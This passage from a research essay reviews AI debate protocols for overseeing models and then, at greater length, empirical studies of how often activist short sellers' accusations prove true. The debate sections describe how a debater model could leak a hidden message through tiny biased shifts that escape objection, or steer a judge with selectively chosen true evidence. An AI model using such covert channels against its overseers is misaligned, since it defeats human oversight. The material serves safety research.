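Prover-estimator debate removes the need to locate the flaw. One model, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose one subclaim and bet that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the judge can settle that subclaim directly, the prover gains the size of the estimator's error for betting in the right direction and loses that amount for betting in the wrong one. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

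Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator can reject the argument as a whole and still give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. An honest prover that can tell all ten subclaims are true gains 0.1 every time with the same bet. Under the older rules, the estimator had to pick the false subclaim, so it would have lost nine debates in ten.

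The payment is proportional to the error. A similar rule encouraged exaggeration when a single critic stated a probability and nobody could challenge it. Here, a prover who knows better can bet against an exaggeration in either direction, at the estimator's expense.

If a subclaim is too complicated for the judge, the prover divides it again. The payment in that round depends on whether the estimator's new probabilities fit its earlier one. An estimator that lied at first must either keep lying until the judge settles the matter or contradict itself. The stakes rise each round so that an honest prover's gain from exposing the lie outweighs its earlier losses.

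The protocol works only for arguments that can survive a little doubt about each part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. In a chain of ten essential steps, ρ is 10, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. Their example of a more stable argument is that a drug works because two thirds of studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

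An honest prover who can answer every subclaim is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the protocol divides the claim. With three divisions, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. Such a small difference would be hard to detect in training. The protocol may also reject a correct claim if every argument for it is unstable or the prover can't answer the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false alarms because a dishonest prover could exploit the same kinds of argument. For mathematical steps, which often depend on every detail, they suggest proof-checking software instead.

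The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't require stability, but it has other limits. It applies to average payments over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The computation the estimator needs also rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each division. One factor in the bound on this computation is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs a good estimator by a method that needs the correct answers, so it shows that such an estimator exists but not that training will find it. The paper's main theorem also needed correction, because an earlier version defined stability in a way that didn't support the proof.

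### Honest arguments with another purpose

An opponent has a reason to correct an omission only if the omission affects who wins. This leaves debaters some freedom in what they omit, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines how they can use it. Its example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants people to blame neglected maintenance can choose evidence that proves the bridge unsafe and also suggests poor maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict about the bridge but also picks up a view on maintenance that nobody has debated.

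They also give a simple case in which every answer is correct. A program has to find one marked item in a list that contains several. It can favour the first or second half of the list, and this choice can carry a hidden message. Checking that the item is marked wouldn't reveal the message.

Their main result concerns a debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can object to any that look wrong. The first side can leak a hidden message by shifting each report slightly up or down according to the message. If the shift is less than an eighth of the gap at which the opponent objects, the chance of winning barely changes. The amount of information guaranteed to leak grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift, until the whole message has leaked.

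These shifts are small inaccuracies that the rules tolerate, so the theorem covers a slightly different case from choosing among true pieces of evidence about the bridge. With the constants in the proof, each shift must be below about 0.04 percentage points, and the guaranteed leak becomes substantial only after millions of rounds. A debate in ordinary language has far fewer rounds, but speakers have much more choice in each one, and the proof provides no estimate for that case.

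Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent object to a persistent bias across many reports, even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. In their model, an unbiased debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a large enough steady bias wins less than 1% of the time. A judge that examines a longer series of reports can detect a smaller bias but has to do more work. This method addresses a steady bias in numbers, but to catch the debater who blames poor maintenance, somebody would need a reason to object to true and relevant evidence.

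### Learning what the judge accepts

Most theory of debate assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. A proposer answers a series of questions, a responder challenges each answer, and the judge rules on each exchange. The debaters never see the correct answers. The paper measures success by how rarely the proposer's answer is wrong.

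The first difficulty is scoring the responder. It can't refute a correct, well-argued answer, so in the worst case it loses every round whatever it does. A designer who compares responders by their worst case therefore can't tell a diligent one from one that agrees with everything. In one small example, an agreeable responder lets wrong answers stand in at least a quarter of rounds on average. If the designer counts only avoidable losses, the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5 in total. A real designer would struggle to do this, because it requires knowing which answers were impossible to refute.

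Even with this better score, opponents can do worse than partners. Lechner and colleagues give an example where opposed debaters can answer wrongly in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The example combines one question whose answer the debaters must learn with many whose answers they already know. On the familiar questions, the proposer has to guess which of two arguments will withstand a challenge, and if it guesses wrong, the responder can defeat a correct answer. The best result the proposer can guarantee is therefore to lose half the rounds. A proposer that keeps guessing at the unfamiliar question also loses half the time, so it matches that result without ever learning the answer.

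The case is artificial, and a sensible proposer could learn the unfamiliar answer from a single verdict. It shows that opposition doesn't always help, but not how often it hurts. The cooperating debaters also share the goal of finding the right answer, whereas developers propose debate for models that may not have that goal. Two models that shared the goal of getting a wrong answer accepted could cooperate to achieve it.

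Cooperation doesn't protect the debaters from a judge who makes mistakes, either. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, if the judge is always right, cooperating debaters average fewer than nine wrong answers in total, however many rounds they play. If the judge errs in an average of k rounds, they average at least 1.5k wrong answers. Each wrong verdict can do more damage in harder problems, because if the debaters would make d mistakes with a reliable judge, k wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. An ordinary learner sees the supposed answers directly, and if 1% of them are wrong, its error rate eventually approaches 1%. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time, the debaters' error rate can stay several times higher than that, however long they train.

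## Large studies of whether short sellers' accusations proved true

Anyone designing a system that pays critics needs to know how often the critics are right. Researchers have tried to measure this for activist short sellers by collecting hundreds of published accusations and tracking what happened to the companies. Courts and regulators rule on only a few accusations, so most studies rely on later events that suggest an accusation was true, such as a company correcting its accounts.

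### Confirmed and disproved accusations

Appel and Fos (2023), in *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds*, tried to check whether the accusations were true. They collected 323 campaigns that 53 hedge funds ran between 1996 and 2019. For the campaigns in a commercial database, they searched news and financial reports for later events that confirmed the accusation. They ignored share prices and left out campaigns that only called a company overvalued. By this measure, 34% of the campaigns succeeded.

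Some of these successes rest on weak evidence. One fund said that a healthcare company's markets were saturated and its customers unhappy. The company fired its chief executive and went bankrupt the next year, which fits the accusation but could have had other causes. The investor Bill Ackman called the supplement seller Herbalife a pyramid scheme. Herbalife later paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled consumers, but the regulator did not call it a pyramid scheme. Appel and Fos counted both as successes and acknowledge that such decisions are partly subjective. The other 66% of campaigns include false accusations as well as accusations that later events neither confirmed nor disproved.

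Appel and Fos found that verifiable accusations were about two thirds more likely to succeed than the rest, which implies success rates of a little under 50% and a little under 30%. They call an accusation verifiable if proof could already exist, for instance in the company's internal records. A claim that a company forged its invoices is verifiable, while a forecast that it will lose customers to a rival is not. Short sellers may be more careful when others can check their claims, but proof of such claims is also easier to find, so the gap probably overstates the difference in honesty.

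Allegations of fraud have a similar record. Appel and Fos cite a 2019 study by Kartapanis in which about 30% of the allegations were confirmed. *Activist Short Sellers* (2023), an article by the student investment club BSIC, gives the same share for a sample of 159 alleged frauds and may be describing the same research.

Ljungqvist and Qian studied 332 reports, of which 285 raised specific concerns. The SEC, the Department of Justice or a stock exchange later disproved only 19% of those 285, and Ljungqvist and Qian conclude that events usually proved the short sellers right. But the two federal agencies formally investigated only a quarter of the companies, so officials may never have checked many of the other 81%.

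### What happened to the accused companies

Other studies record what happened to each company without deciding whether the accusation was true. *Responding to Activist Short Sellers* (Brendel and Ryans, 2021) covers 351 reports that 25 short sellers published between 1996 and 2018. *Persistence of Activist Short-Sellers' Performance* (Hu and Walther, 2020) covers 316 campaigns by 36 activists who began publishing in 2009 or later. All the companies in both samples were listed in the US, as were Ljungqvist and Qian's 113. The table gives the share of cases with each outcome.

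| Later event | Ljungqvist and Qian | Brendel and Ryans | Hu and Walther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company lost its stock exchange listing | 35% | 25% | 7.6% |
| Auditor changed | 38% | 7% | 3.5% |
| Company restated its accounts | 23% | 15% | not given |
| Fraud charges or SEC accounting enforcement | 8% | 6% | not given |
| Shareholders brought a class action | 53% | not given | 24.1% |
| Management changed | 80% | not given | 21.5% |

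These rates differ partly because the studies covered different kinds of accusations. Fraud allegations appeared in 54% of the reports Brendel and Ryans studied but only 14% of the campaigns Hu and Walther studied. The rates also depend on definitions, since Hu and Walther count a delisting only if it followed liquidation or poor performance. The highest figure comes from Luc Paugam, Hervé Stolowy and Yves Gendron's research on the best-known short sellers. Half of the companies in that study lost their listing, had trading suspended or went bankrupt, according to HEC Paris' *Companies attacked by major activist short-sellers are often delisted*.

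A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is the closest thing to the company admitting fault. But it may correct only a small error that the short seller never mentioned. It also can't confirm an accusation unrelated to accounting, such as a claim that a drug doesn't work.

Action by a regulator is stronger evidence if it concerns the conduct the short seller alleged. Brendel and Ryans read the SEC's enforcement releases and found that 64% addressed issues from the short seller's report. True accusations can also go unpunished, because the SEC weighs the cost of an investigation and the likely penalty before it opens a case. In Ljungqvist and Qian's sample, the authorities opened 14 fraud investigations and brought charges in nine.

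Delisting is more common but harder to interpret. Some companies would have been delisted anyway, and Brendel and Ryans found steady delistings among similar companies that the short sellers in their sample had not attacked. The delisting rate among accused companies was highest in the month of the report, at about 3%. In the fastest cases, Brendel and Ryans found that exchanges had used their discretion to protect investors, often citing missing filings or poor answers to the exchange's questions. The exchanges may have found real problems, but the short sellers' reports may have prompted them to look.

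A false report can also damage a healthy company. Wong and Zhao's *Post-apocalyptic* found that companies' investment fell by an average of 7.2% after an attack, and the money they raised fell by 24.5%. Their tests suggest that these drops didn't happen simply because short sellers had picked companies already in decline. A company that needs new loans to survive could therefore go bankrupt because lenders believed a false accusation. A study that treats bankruptcy as confirmation would then record the accusation as true.

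Auditor changes have the same weakness. An auditor may resign because it has found fraud or because it fears being blamed if fraud turns up, and some companies change auditors to save money. Auditor resignations rose by 52% after the reports in Brendel and Ryans' sample, but either of the first two motives, or both, could explain the rise.

Shareholder lawsuits are even less independent of the accusation. Molk and Partnoy (2022), in *The Long-Term Effects of Short Selling and Negative Activism*, found more securities litigation and regulatory action against targeted companies. But Appel and Fos cite evidence from the same two researchers that lawyers often base class actions on short sellers' research. Such lawsuits repeat the accusation, so they do little to confirm it.

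The studies also disagree about whether the companies' businesses got worse. Molk and Partnoy report a decline in operating performance, whereas Appel and Fos found no clear change in average profitability, though bankruptcies increased. The companies Hu and Walther studied earned slightly more than expected, on average, over the following year.

All of these measures judge a whole report at once. The average report in Brendel and Ryans' sample raised 5.7 issues, so a delisting may vindicate one claim and leave the rest unproven. Brendel says in China Business Knowledge's *Responding to activist short seller attacks* that short sellers commonly make many allegations and "hope some of them would stick". Brendel and Ryans suggest that making many allegations may also protect a short seller in a defamation case, where a few true claims might be enough for a reasonable defence. A critic whose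 pay depends on how the whole report is judged has little reason to leave out weak claims.

### Fraud, overvaluation and lasting price falls

A lasting fall in share price is the easiest measure to collect, because prices are available for every company. In Ljungqvist and Qian's sample, prices fell by an average of 21.9% relative to the market over three months and 56.8% over a year. The activists did not disclose their trades, so Ljungqvist and Qian estimated what a short seller would have made by taking a position five days before publishing and holding it for three months. The average profit was 18.2%, after borrowing fees and an adjustment for risk.

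If a short seller says only that a share is overpriced, a lasting price fall supports the claim, although bad luck or a scare could also cause it. If the accusation is fraud, the price shows only what investors believe. In August 2019 General Electric's shares fell 11% in a day after an accusation of accounting fraud, but later recovered. A researcher who relied on the recovery would have classed the accusation as false, yet in December 2020 the company paid $200 million to settle an SEC case on related issues.

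*Negative Activism* (Bliss, Molk and Partnoy, 2020) compared prices after different kinds of accusation in 825 campaigns from 2009 to 2016. The table shows average returns relative to the market from the day before publication to the day after, and average and median returns over the following year.

| Main allegation | Campaigns | Three days, average | One year, average | One year, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
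| Major business fraud | 77 | −15.6% | −34.9% | −47.5% |
| Accounting fraud | 63 | −10.4% | −15.7% | −33.2% |
| Misleading accounting | 73 | −3.9% | −13.8% | −16.6% |
| Overvaluation | 159 | −4.6% | −22.9% | −27.0% |

Investors reacted more strongly to fraud allegations than to claims of overvaluation. A year later, however, the average loss was larger for overvaluation than for accounting fraud. The median loss was larger for accounting fraud, though, so a minority of the companies accused of it must have done much better than the rest. Across all 825 campaigns, 72% of the companies did worse than the market over the year. That figure isn't an accuracy rate, because many shares trail the market in any year without any accusation.

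These campaigns are all activist short selling, which Bliss and colleagues call informational negative activism. They distinguish it from operational negative activism, in which the investor tries to damage the company itself. In 2015, for example, hedge funds run by Kyle Bass bet against drug companies and then challenged their patents. In 2017 a man who had bet against the shares of the football club Borussia Dortmund bombed the team's bus. A payment that depends on the price alone rewards a critic for creating a flaw as well as for finding one. Bliss and colleagues' third category, unintentional negative activism, covers investors who buy a stake hoping to raise the price but instead cause it to fall.

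### Companies that investigate or sue

Investors could learn little about whether an accusation was true from the company's response, even though the company knows more about its own accounts than they do. Brendel and Ryans found that 69% of accused companies made no public response within two weeks. Of these, 24% later lost their listings, compared with 26% of the companies that responded. The rate was also 26% among companies that issued a denial.

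Internal investigations were a much worse sign. Fourteen companies hired outside lawyers to look into the accusations. Three announced that the investigation had cleared them, six disclosed wrongdoing, and the other five never published the results and lost their listings. Directors have a legal duty to investigate strong signs of fraud, so they probably ordered these investigations when the accusation already looked credible. We can therefore infer little from these cases about the typical report.

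About 20 companies sued the short seller or threatened to. None of them faced SEC accounting enforcement, but half later lost their listings, twice the rate for the whole sample. Brendel and Ryans suggest that a guilty company might sue as a bluff, hoping that a short seller with little money will retract. An innocent company might also sue, and the expense could help convince investors that the report is false.

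The link between suing and delisting is also uncertain. The difference in delisting rates was 23 percentage points after Brendel and Ryans adjusted for differences between the companies. When they also adjusted for the year and the short seller, it fell to 6 points, which could easily be due to chance. They had not predicted the link, and they suggest that large losses may have led the companies to sue.

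Grizzly Research's *Defamation Lawsuits Against Activist Short Sellers And The Future Stock Performance* makes a stronger case that companies sue as a bluff. It examined 1,100 reports on 906 companies from January 2018 to August 2025 and found 24 lawsuits. The stocks of companies that sued returned an average of −72% relative to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, compared with −29.4% for those that didn't sue. Grizzly is itself a short seller and faced three of the 24 lawsuits, so it benefits if investors treat a lawsuit as a sign of guilt.

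Companies may sue only after their shares have already fallen a long way, so Grizzly also measured returns from the day of the lawsuit. The average was still −66%. But Grizzly had only 24 cases, and it compared the companies only with the index, without adjusting for their size or financial condition. Eight of the lawsuits ended in a settlement or a ruling for the company, and most of those companies' shares also did badly. A lawsuit may therefore be a warning to investors, but a later price fall doesn't show that the short seller's claims were true.

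Three partners at the law firm Skadden advised companies that suing is not an effective response to a short seller's accusations. Mitts (2023) rejects that advice in *Why Short Attacks May Compel a Company to Sue*. If an innocent company can have good reasons to sue, investors should be slower to treat a lawsuit as a bluff.

### Which track records predict later success

A critic's past accuracy is useful to a judge only if it predicts future accuracy. To test whether it does, Hu and Walther examined the campaigns each activist had launched at least a year before a new one. They calculated how the earlier targets' shares had performed and how many of those companies had been delisted.

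Hu and Walther found that the share returns on an activist's past targets did not predict the returns on the next target over any period they measured, but past delistings did predict later ones. Activists with more past delistings also tended to pick companies that later reported disappointing earnings, faced class actions and replaced their leaders. One explanation is that a short seller can be right about a company but wrong about when investors will accept it. Hu and Walther add that poor skill or occasional manipulation could also explain the lack of a pattern in returns, but not the pattern in delistings.

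Activists who fail may stop publishing, which would leave only the successful ones in the data. Hu and Walther repeated their tests on those who had stayed active, and the results held. The evidence is still limited, since only about 24 of the 316 campaigns (7.6%) were followed by a delisting. An activist who specialises in fragile companies might also build a record of delistings without being especially good at finding fraud.

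Investors seem to take these records into account. Share prices fell further on the day of an accusation if more of the activist's past targets had been delisted. Ljungqvist and Qian found a similar reaction when they measured the returns on an activist's earlier reports that a third party had confirmed. If those reports had been profitable, the next target's shares fell by an average of 12.5% on the first day, compared with 4.5% for activists with a weaker record. A good record therefore lets short sellers make a larger profit sooner, which gives them a reason to protect that record. It would also make an occasional false report more profitable, as Benabou and Laroque's model predicts.

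The amount of short selling before publication may give investors further information. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* (2024) describes a study in which the share prices of heavily shorted companies did 25 percentage points worse over the next year than those of lightly shorted ones, even after the researchers allowed for the activist's record. The link was stronger when borrowing the shares was expensive and the fee was volatile. This fits the idea that people risk more money on accusations they have good reason to believe, but the result has the same weakness as other price measures.

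### The range of accuracy

In the studies that tried to settle accusations, about 30% to 34% proved true, while authorities disproved 19% in Ljungqvist and Qian's sample. If 34% were true and 19% false among the same 100 accusations, 47 would remain unsettled, and the short sellers' precision (the share of their accusations that were true) would lie between 34% and 81%. It would be 64% if the unsettled accusations were true as often as the settled ones, but nobody knows whether they are. The figures come from different samples and loose definitions of success, so even the ends of this range are approximate.

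The range applies mainly to established short sellers. Ljungqvist and Qian included only activists who had targeted at least two companies, and Brendel and Ryans required more than one report. Hu and Walther left out each activist's first campaign, and Appel and Fos studied only hedge funds that published under their own names. These rules exclude most people who make one accusation under a pseudonym and disappear. Such people have the least reputation to lose and are probably less accurate.

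Short sellers also choose which bets to make public. Bliss and colleagues point out that US law did not require short sellers to disclose their positions during these years, and that they had reason to publicise only their most persuasive cases. Lawsuits and hostile investigations also discouraged them from speaking out. The published accusations may therefore be more accurate than short sellers' private suspicions, and some true suspicions never became public.

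## Share prices after an attack

Restatements and delistings can take years to appear, so researchers also study the share price in the days after an attack. The price should fall and stay down if the accusation is true and new to investors, but recover if investors find out it is false. On a chart, the fall and recovery form a V, which opponents of short selling often treat as a sign of "short and distort".

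### Pseudonymous attacks on Seeking Alpha

The most influential evidence of share prices falling after an attack and then recovering comes from *Short and Distort* (Mitts, 2020). Mitts collected articles published from 2010 to 2017 in the "Short Ideas" category of Seeking Alpha, where authors can use invented names. He left out companies worth less than $2 billion and any article that appeared within a week of another about the same company. He counted an author as pseudonymous if three hired workers agreed that the author's profile did not identify a real person.

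Pseudonymous authors may attack different kinds of companies than named authors do, so Mitts matched each article in one group with the most similar article in the other. He compared the articles' publication dates and their targets' size, profits, industry and volatility, among other things. This left 1,720 pseudonymous articles and 1,180 by named authors.

Share prices fell by about 1% relative to the wider market around publication, whether the article's author was pseudonymous or named. After the pseudonymous articles, prices recovered by 0.33 percentage points between the second and fifth trading days, just under a third of the fall. There was no such recovery after the articles by named authors.

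Among articles followed by an initial fall in the share price, Mitts' estimates imply that after a 10% drop, the price would fall by another 1.3 percentage points if the author was named and recover by about 0.5 points if the author was pseudonymous. Most of that gap comes from the continued fall after named authors' articles. This suggests that named authors brought more lasting news, but it is weaker evidence that pseudonymous authors spread lies.

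A reversal is also weak evidence about any single article. By one of Mitts' measures, the price did better in the days after the initial reaction than during it for 55% of pseudonymous articles and 50% of articles by named authors.

Mitts then looked for signs that somebody had traded on advance knowledge of the articles. A put option gains value when a share price falls, and a call option when it rises. He used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period, so that anything affecting both equally cancels out. He also compared puts with calls. On the day of publication, outstanding calls were about 8% lower relative to puts for the pseudonymous authors' targets than expected from the comparison group. From the second to the fifth day, the balance shifted back towards calls by about 9%.

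The figures for outstanding options lag by a day, so somebody must have bought many of those puts the day before publication. Few people besides the author would have known an article was coming. Mitts accepts that he can't prove the author was trading.

### The $20.1 billion estimate

Mitts estimated that people who sold shares in the first five trading days, starting with the day of publication, received $20.1 billion too little. He valued every share traded on those days at the price on the following day and subtracted what the sellers had received, so the buyers' gain equals the sellers' loss.

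The $20.1 billion shortfall is large because the companies are large. It was about 0.4% of the roughly $4.9 trillion of their shares that investors traded over the five days. Mitts also didn't adjust prices here for the market's general rise. If shares gain 10% a year, they rise by about 0.12% over the three trading days between the average sale and the final price. That alone would account for more than a quarter of the shortfall.

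### Authors who disappear

Mitts also tested his claim that discredited authors switch names. He found that 23% of pseudonymous articles were their author's last, compared with 19% of named ones. When the price drops after a pseudonymous author's earlier attacks had mostly reversed and the latest attack barely moved the price, that attack was the author's last about 95% of the time.

But Mitts notes that named authors who had lost their credibility also stopped posting, so authors may give up once readers stop trusting them, whether or not they can switch to another name.

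Mitts looked for authors who had returned under new names by comparing each article's style, including its punctuation and word lengths, with the work of authors who had already stopped publishing. Pseudonymous articles resembled that earlier work slightly more, but the difference could easily be chance. The resemblance grew as authors published more, and Mitts suggests this is because they stop disguising their style once investors trust them. In the paper's online appendix, he advises caution because the sample is small. The test also averages over all the former authors, so it doesn't connect any new name to a particular old one. Authors have a good reason to switch names, according to reputation theory, but Mitts did not identify anyone who had done so.

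### Block's reply

Carson Block runs Muddy Waters, the firm that attacked St. Jude. In *Distorting the Shorts* (2022), a paper filed with the SEC, Block reanalysed Mitts' data and called his conclusions baseless.

Both men had money at stake. Block earns his living from activist short selling. Mitts had signed a petition for tighter rules on it and had worked as a paid consultant for companies that short sellers had targeted. Block targeted one of these companies, Burford Capital, and an English court called Mitts' analysis of trading in its shares "fundamentally flawed". Mitts told The Japan Times that he stopped consulting for targeted companies in April 2020, and he declined to comment on Block's paper. Mitts published his data, so other people can check both men's calculations.

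Block divided the 1,720 pseudonymous articles into three groups.

| Group | Articles | Price movement |
|---|---|---|
| Author disclosed a short position | 359 | Fell, with no significant rebound |
| Other articles within 10 days of an earnings announcement | 402 | Fell and rebounded in a V |
| All remaining articles | 959 | Fell by only 0.27% over three days |

Seeking Alpha generally requires authors to disclose their positions, and only 21% of these authors said they were short. If every author with missing data was also short, the share would still be only 41%. Mitts responded in *The New York Times*, as quoted by Block, that some authors could be lying. That is possible, but Mitts still has no evidence that most of them were short sellers, so Block's objection holds. The articles Block read also support it. In one that was hardly an attack, the author called the restaurant chain Chipotle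 a "wonderful company" whose shares were too expensive.

The middle row is more damaging. Earnings announcements move share prices and attract options trading even when nobody publishes an article, and Mitts did not match articles by how close they were to an announcement. Block found that put buying near these announcements kept rising after publication, whereas one would expect a manipulator to sell. But a manipulator might also choose to publish during earnings season. Settling this would require comparing pseudonymous and named articles published equally close to an announcement.

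Block also accuses Mitts of choosing the $2 billion cut-off to produce a V, pointing out that the V vanishes when companies worth $1.5 billion are included. This accusation is less convincing, since Block himself found that the V generally sharpens as the cut-off rises above $2 billion. Mitts also had a reason for the limit, because the prices of small companies adjust slowly and erratically. Still, only about 26% of activist campaigns in a commercial database targeted companies above the cut-off, so Mitts' result may not apply to the rest.

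The two also disagree about Insulet, an insulin pump maker that is Mitts' only detailed example. On November 29, 2016, a writer called SkyTides published an article attacking the company. Its shares fell by 7% in three days and had almost fully recovered two trading days later. Mitts points to a large purchase of puts the day before the article. Block replies that this was SkyTides' second article about Insulet, that the shares had risen by 5.6% on the day of the first, and that similar companies' shares also fell and recovered. He also published part of a tax form on which SkyTides reported trading just 14 put contracts, for a profit of $1,370.

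Block's figures support his account of the fall, but only partly support his account of the recovery. Ten comparable companies fell by an average of 5.2% over the same three days, about three quarters of Insulet's drop. They then regained 2.3 percentage points, while Insulet regained 6.7. The tax form makes it unlikely that SkyTides manipulated the stock, but it can't show who bought the other puts.

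Block argues that the $20.1 billion is only 0.02% of the companies' combined value. But he includes shares that nobody traded and counts a company's whole value again for each article about it. It is fairer to compare the $20.1 billion with only the shares that were traded, and it is still a small share of those, at 0.4%.

Block's objections show that many of the authors Mitts studied were probably not short sellers, and that earnings announcements may explain much of the V-shaped price pattern. They don't establish that Mitts' work is fraudulent, as Block repeatedly claims. A modest finding remains: prices at large companies recovered more after pseudonymous articles than after named ones, though neither man has proved why.

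### When the price rises instead

Prices can also mislead by rising after an attack. *How Can Bad News Increase Price?* (Stice-Lawrence, Wong and Zhao, 2021) studied 1,427 attacks by 181 prominent short sellers between 2006 and 2020. The share price rose at first in about 30% of cases.

They attribute many of these rises to short squeezes. When a price goes up, short sellers may buy back shares to limit their losses, or because their brokers demand it. Their buying pushes the price higher and forces other short sellers to buy too. An attack can encourage this by revealing that somebody has a large short position. In April 2014, for example, the short seller Richard Pearson bet against the drug company Synageva. Company insiders bought its shares seven times the next day, and the price rose by more than 10%, then lost the entire gain over the following quarter.

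A price that rises only because of forced buying should fall again later. Stice-Lawrence and colleagues found that 53% of first-day rises had fully reversed after three months, compared with 34% of first-day falls. Short sellers also bought back more shares in the suspected squeezes than at other heavily shorted companies that had just reported good earnings. The researchers found no sign that misleading company announcements or a surge of media attention explained the pattern.

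The published version of *Short Squeezes After Short-Selling Attacks* (2025) estimates that 15% of attacks lead to a squeeze. This estimate counts every price rise that later reverses as a squeeze, though some would have reversed anyway. If rises normally reversed as often as falls do, squeezes would account for the reversal after only about 5% of attacks. Squeezes were less likely when the short seller had credible evidence and more likely when the short seller was well known.

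Squeezes cause temporary rises, so they can't explain the V that Mitts found, which starts with a fall. But they make an early price rise poor evidence against an accusation, and they make honest attacks riskier. The 2021 paper estimates that short sellers lost an average of $70 million in a suspected squeeze, assuming they had to cover at the highest price, compared with a profit of $35 million in a successful campaign.

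The falls also give reason for caution about Vs. Although these short sellers were prominent, about a third of the first-day falls they caused had disappeared within three months. A company may release unrelated good news in that time, or the whole market may rise. Investors may also overreact to an accusation that is true but minor.

Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas (2024) tested the V-shaped price pattern more directly, using campaigns in which activists alleged fraud. In a third of the campaigns, the share price fell and rebounded within five days. If the accusations in those campaigns were false, the companies should have done better in the long run than the other targets, but there was no systematic difference. The researchers also found no systematic evidence that activists closed their short positions quickly to profit before a rebound. Appel and Fos found no evidence that hedge funds used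 their public campaigns to manipulate prices. These results concern activists who mostly used their own names, so they don't rule out manipulation by the pseudonymous authors.

### What investors could see at the time

The amount of short selling before an attack is a better signal than the V. Ahn and colleagues reason that publishing exposes a short seller to costs and risks, so it is worthwhile only if the expected fall in price is large enough. Suppose one short seller expects to spend 5% of a position's value on borrowing fees and other costs, and another expects to spend 20%. If both publish, the second has probably found something worse. The inference is stronger if the position is also large.

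Besides the 25-point gap in returns, the heavily shorted companies in the study were more likely to change auditors, restate their accounts or lose their listings for poor performance. Investors can see only part of this signal, because published US figures usually give the total short selling in a company, not who holds each position or why. Some investors short a share only to offset a risk elsewhere.

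Investors seem to give a little weight to whether an author uses a real name, which they can see immediately. Dyer and Kim (2021), in *Anonymous Equity Research*, found that prices reacted less to anonymous research of all kinds, and that the difference faded as authors earned a good reputation or came under closer monitoring. The difference was only about 0.15 percentage points, according to Institutional Investor's *Secretly Insiders Are Likely Promoting Their Companies on Seeking Alpha*. Many honest authors have reasons to hide their names, such as an employer's rules or the threat of a lawsuit, so investors would lose information by ignoring all anonymous research.

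*Detecting Opportunistic Behavior in Short Campaigns* found more signs of opportunism when several campaigns targeted the same company at once, especially if their authors were well connected and had less reputation to lose. Several attacks on one company may therefore not be independent, and a judge who counts critics without asking whether they know each other could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

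Some short sellers also publish a target price, the price they think the shares should fall to. *Pessimistic Target Prices by Short Sellers* (Madelaine, Paugam and colleagues, 2021) examined 637 attacks with such targets. The short sellers predicted an average fall of 65%, but after a year the average fall was 7% and the median was 16%.

The most extreme price targets were followed by the largest falls, according to Klement's summary of the same data in *When short-sellers attack*. Companies with targets 70% or more below the current price lost 20% to 30% on average over the year, while those with milder targets tended to gain. Short sellers therefore exaggerated, but investors could still use the order of their targets to distinguish serious cases from weaker ones.

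HEC Paris' *How Activist Short Sellers Move a Stock* (2026), a summary of the researchers' later work, reports that about half of short sellers give a price target only in some campaigns, when they think their evidence is strong. Reports with targets were longer, cited more sources and contained more numbers. Investors also reacted faster to short sellers whose earlier targets had been more accurate, so targets can serve as a track record.

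### How quickly prices adjusted

Investors partly distinguished stronger attacks from weaker ones on the first day. Stice-Lawrence and colleagues found that 19% of first-day falls larger than 10% had fully reversed after three months, compared with 34% of all first-day falls. Larger falls need a bigger recovery to reverse, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because large rises reversed about as often as small ones. Shares also fell 1.4 percentage points further over the first two days when the short seller gave a target price.

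The rest of the price adjustment took much longer. Heavily shorted companies went on to do much worse over the next year, which should not have happened if investors had fully used the short-selling figures available at publication. Small investors were especially slow to react. HEC Paris reports that they did not sell more when the predicted fall was larger, and sometimes bought after a mild warning, usually before the price fell further. Prices therefore separated serious attacks from weak ones only roughly at first, and kept separating them for up to a year. It is less certain how well prices separated true accusations from false ones, because none of these studies checked the accusations.

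A short seller can take a profit long before then. In February 2020, Mitts and 11 other law professors asked the SEC to require short sellers who announce a position to update investors when it changes. They also wanted the SEC to make clear that covering soon after an attack can be fraud if the short seller hasn't disclosed the plan. The short seller Marc Cohodes proposed that anyone who opens a large position and publishes market-moving information should have to hold the position for at least ten days.

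Making short sellers wait a few days before closing their positions would remove only part of the reward for a misleading attack. On Mitts' figures, someone who shorted the pseudonymous authors' targets and waited until the fifth day would still have profited from about two thirds of the average fall. Stice-Lawrence and colleagues object that a compulsory holding period would also trap honest short sellers in a squeeze, since other traders would know that they couldn't buy shares to close their positions. Waiting a year would give investors more time to judge the accusation, but the short seller would have to pay to borrow the shares throughout and have enough money to survive any squeeze.

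## Accusations that were right when authorities doubted them

Regulators and prosecutors also judge short sellers' accusations when they decide whether to investigate the company. Sometimes they investigate the short seller instead. Cases in which the short seller later proved right show how officials make mistakes, but not how often, because few people remember the false accusations that officials rightly dismissed.

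### Wirecard

Early critics of Wirecard, a German card payment processor, argued that more of its business came from gambling and pornography than it admitted, which would explain its high profit margins. When Wirecard blamed them for a fall in its share price, the German financial regulator, BaFin, investigated them. Courts convicted two of them of market manipulation, according to GlobalCapital's *Reckoning begins for BaFin after it pursued Wirecard foes, not fraudsters*.

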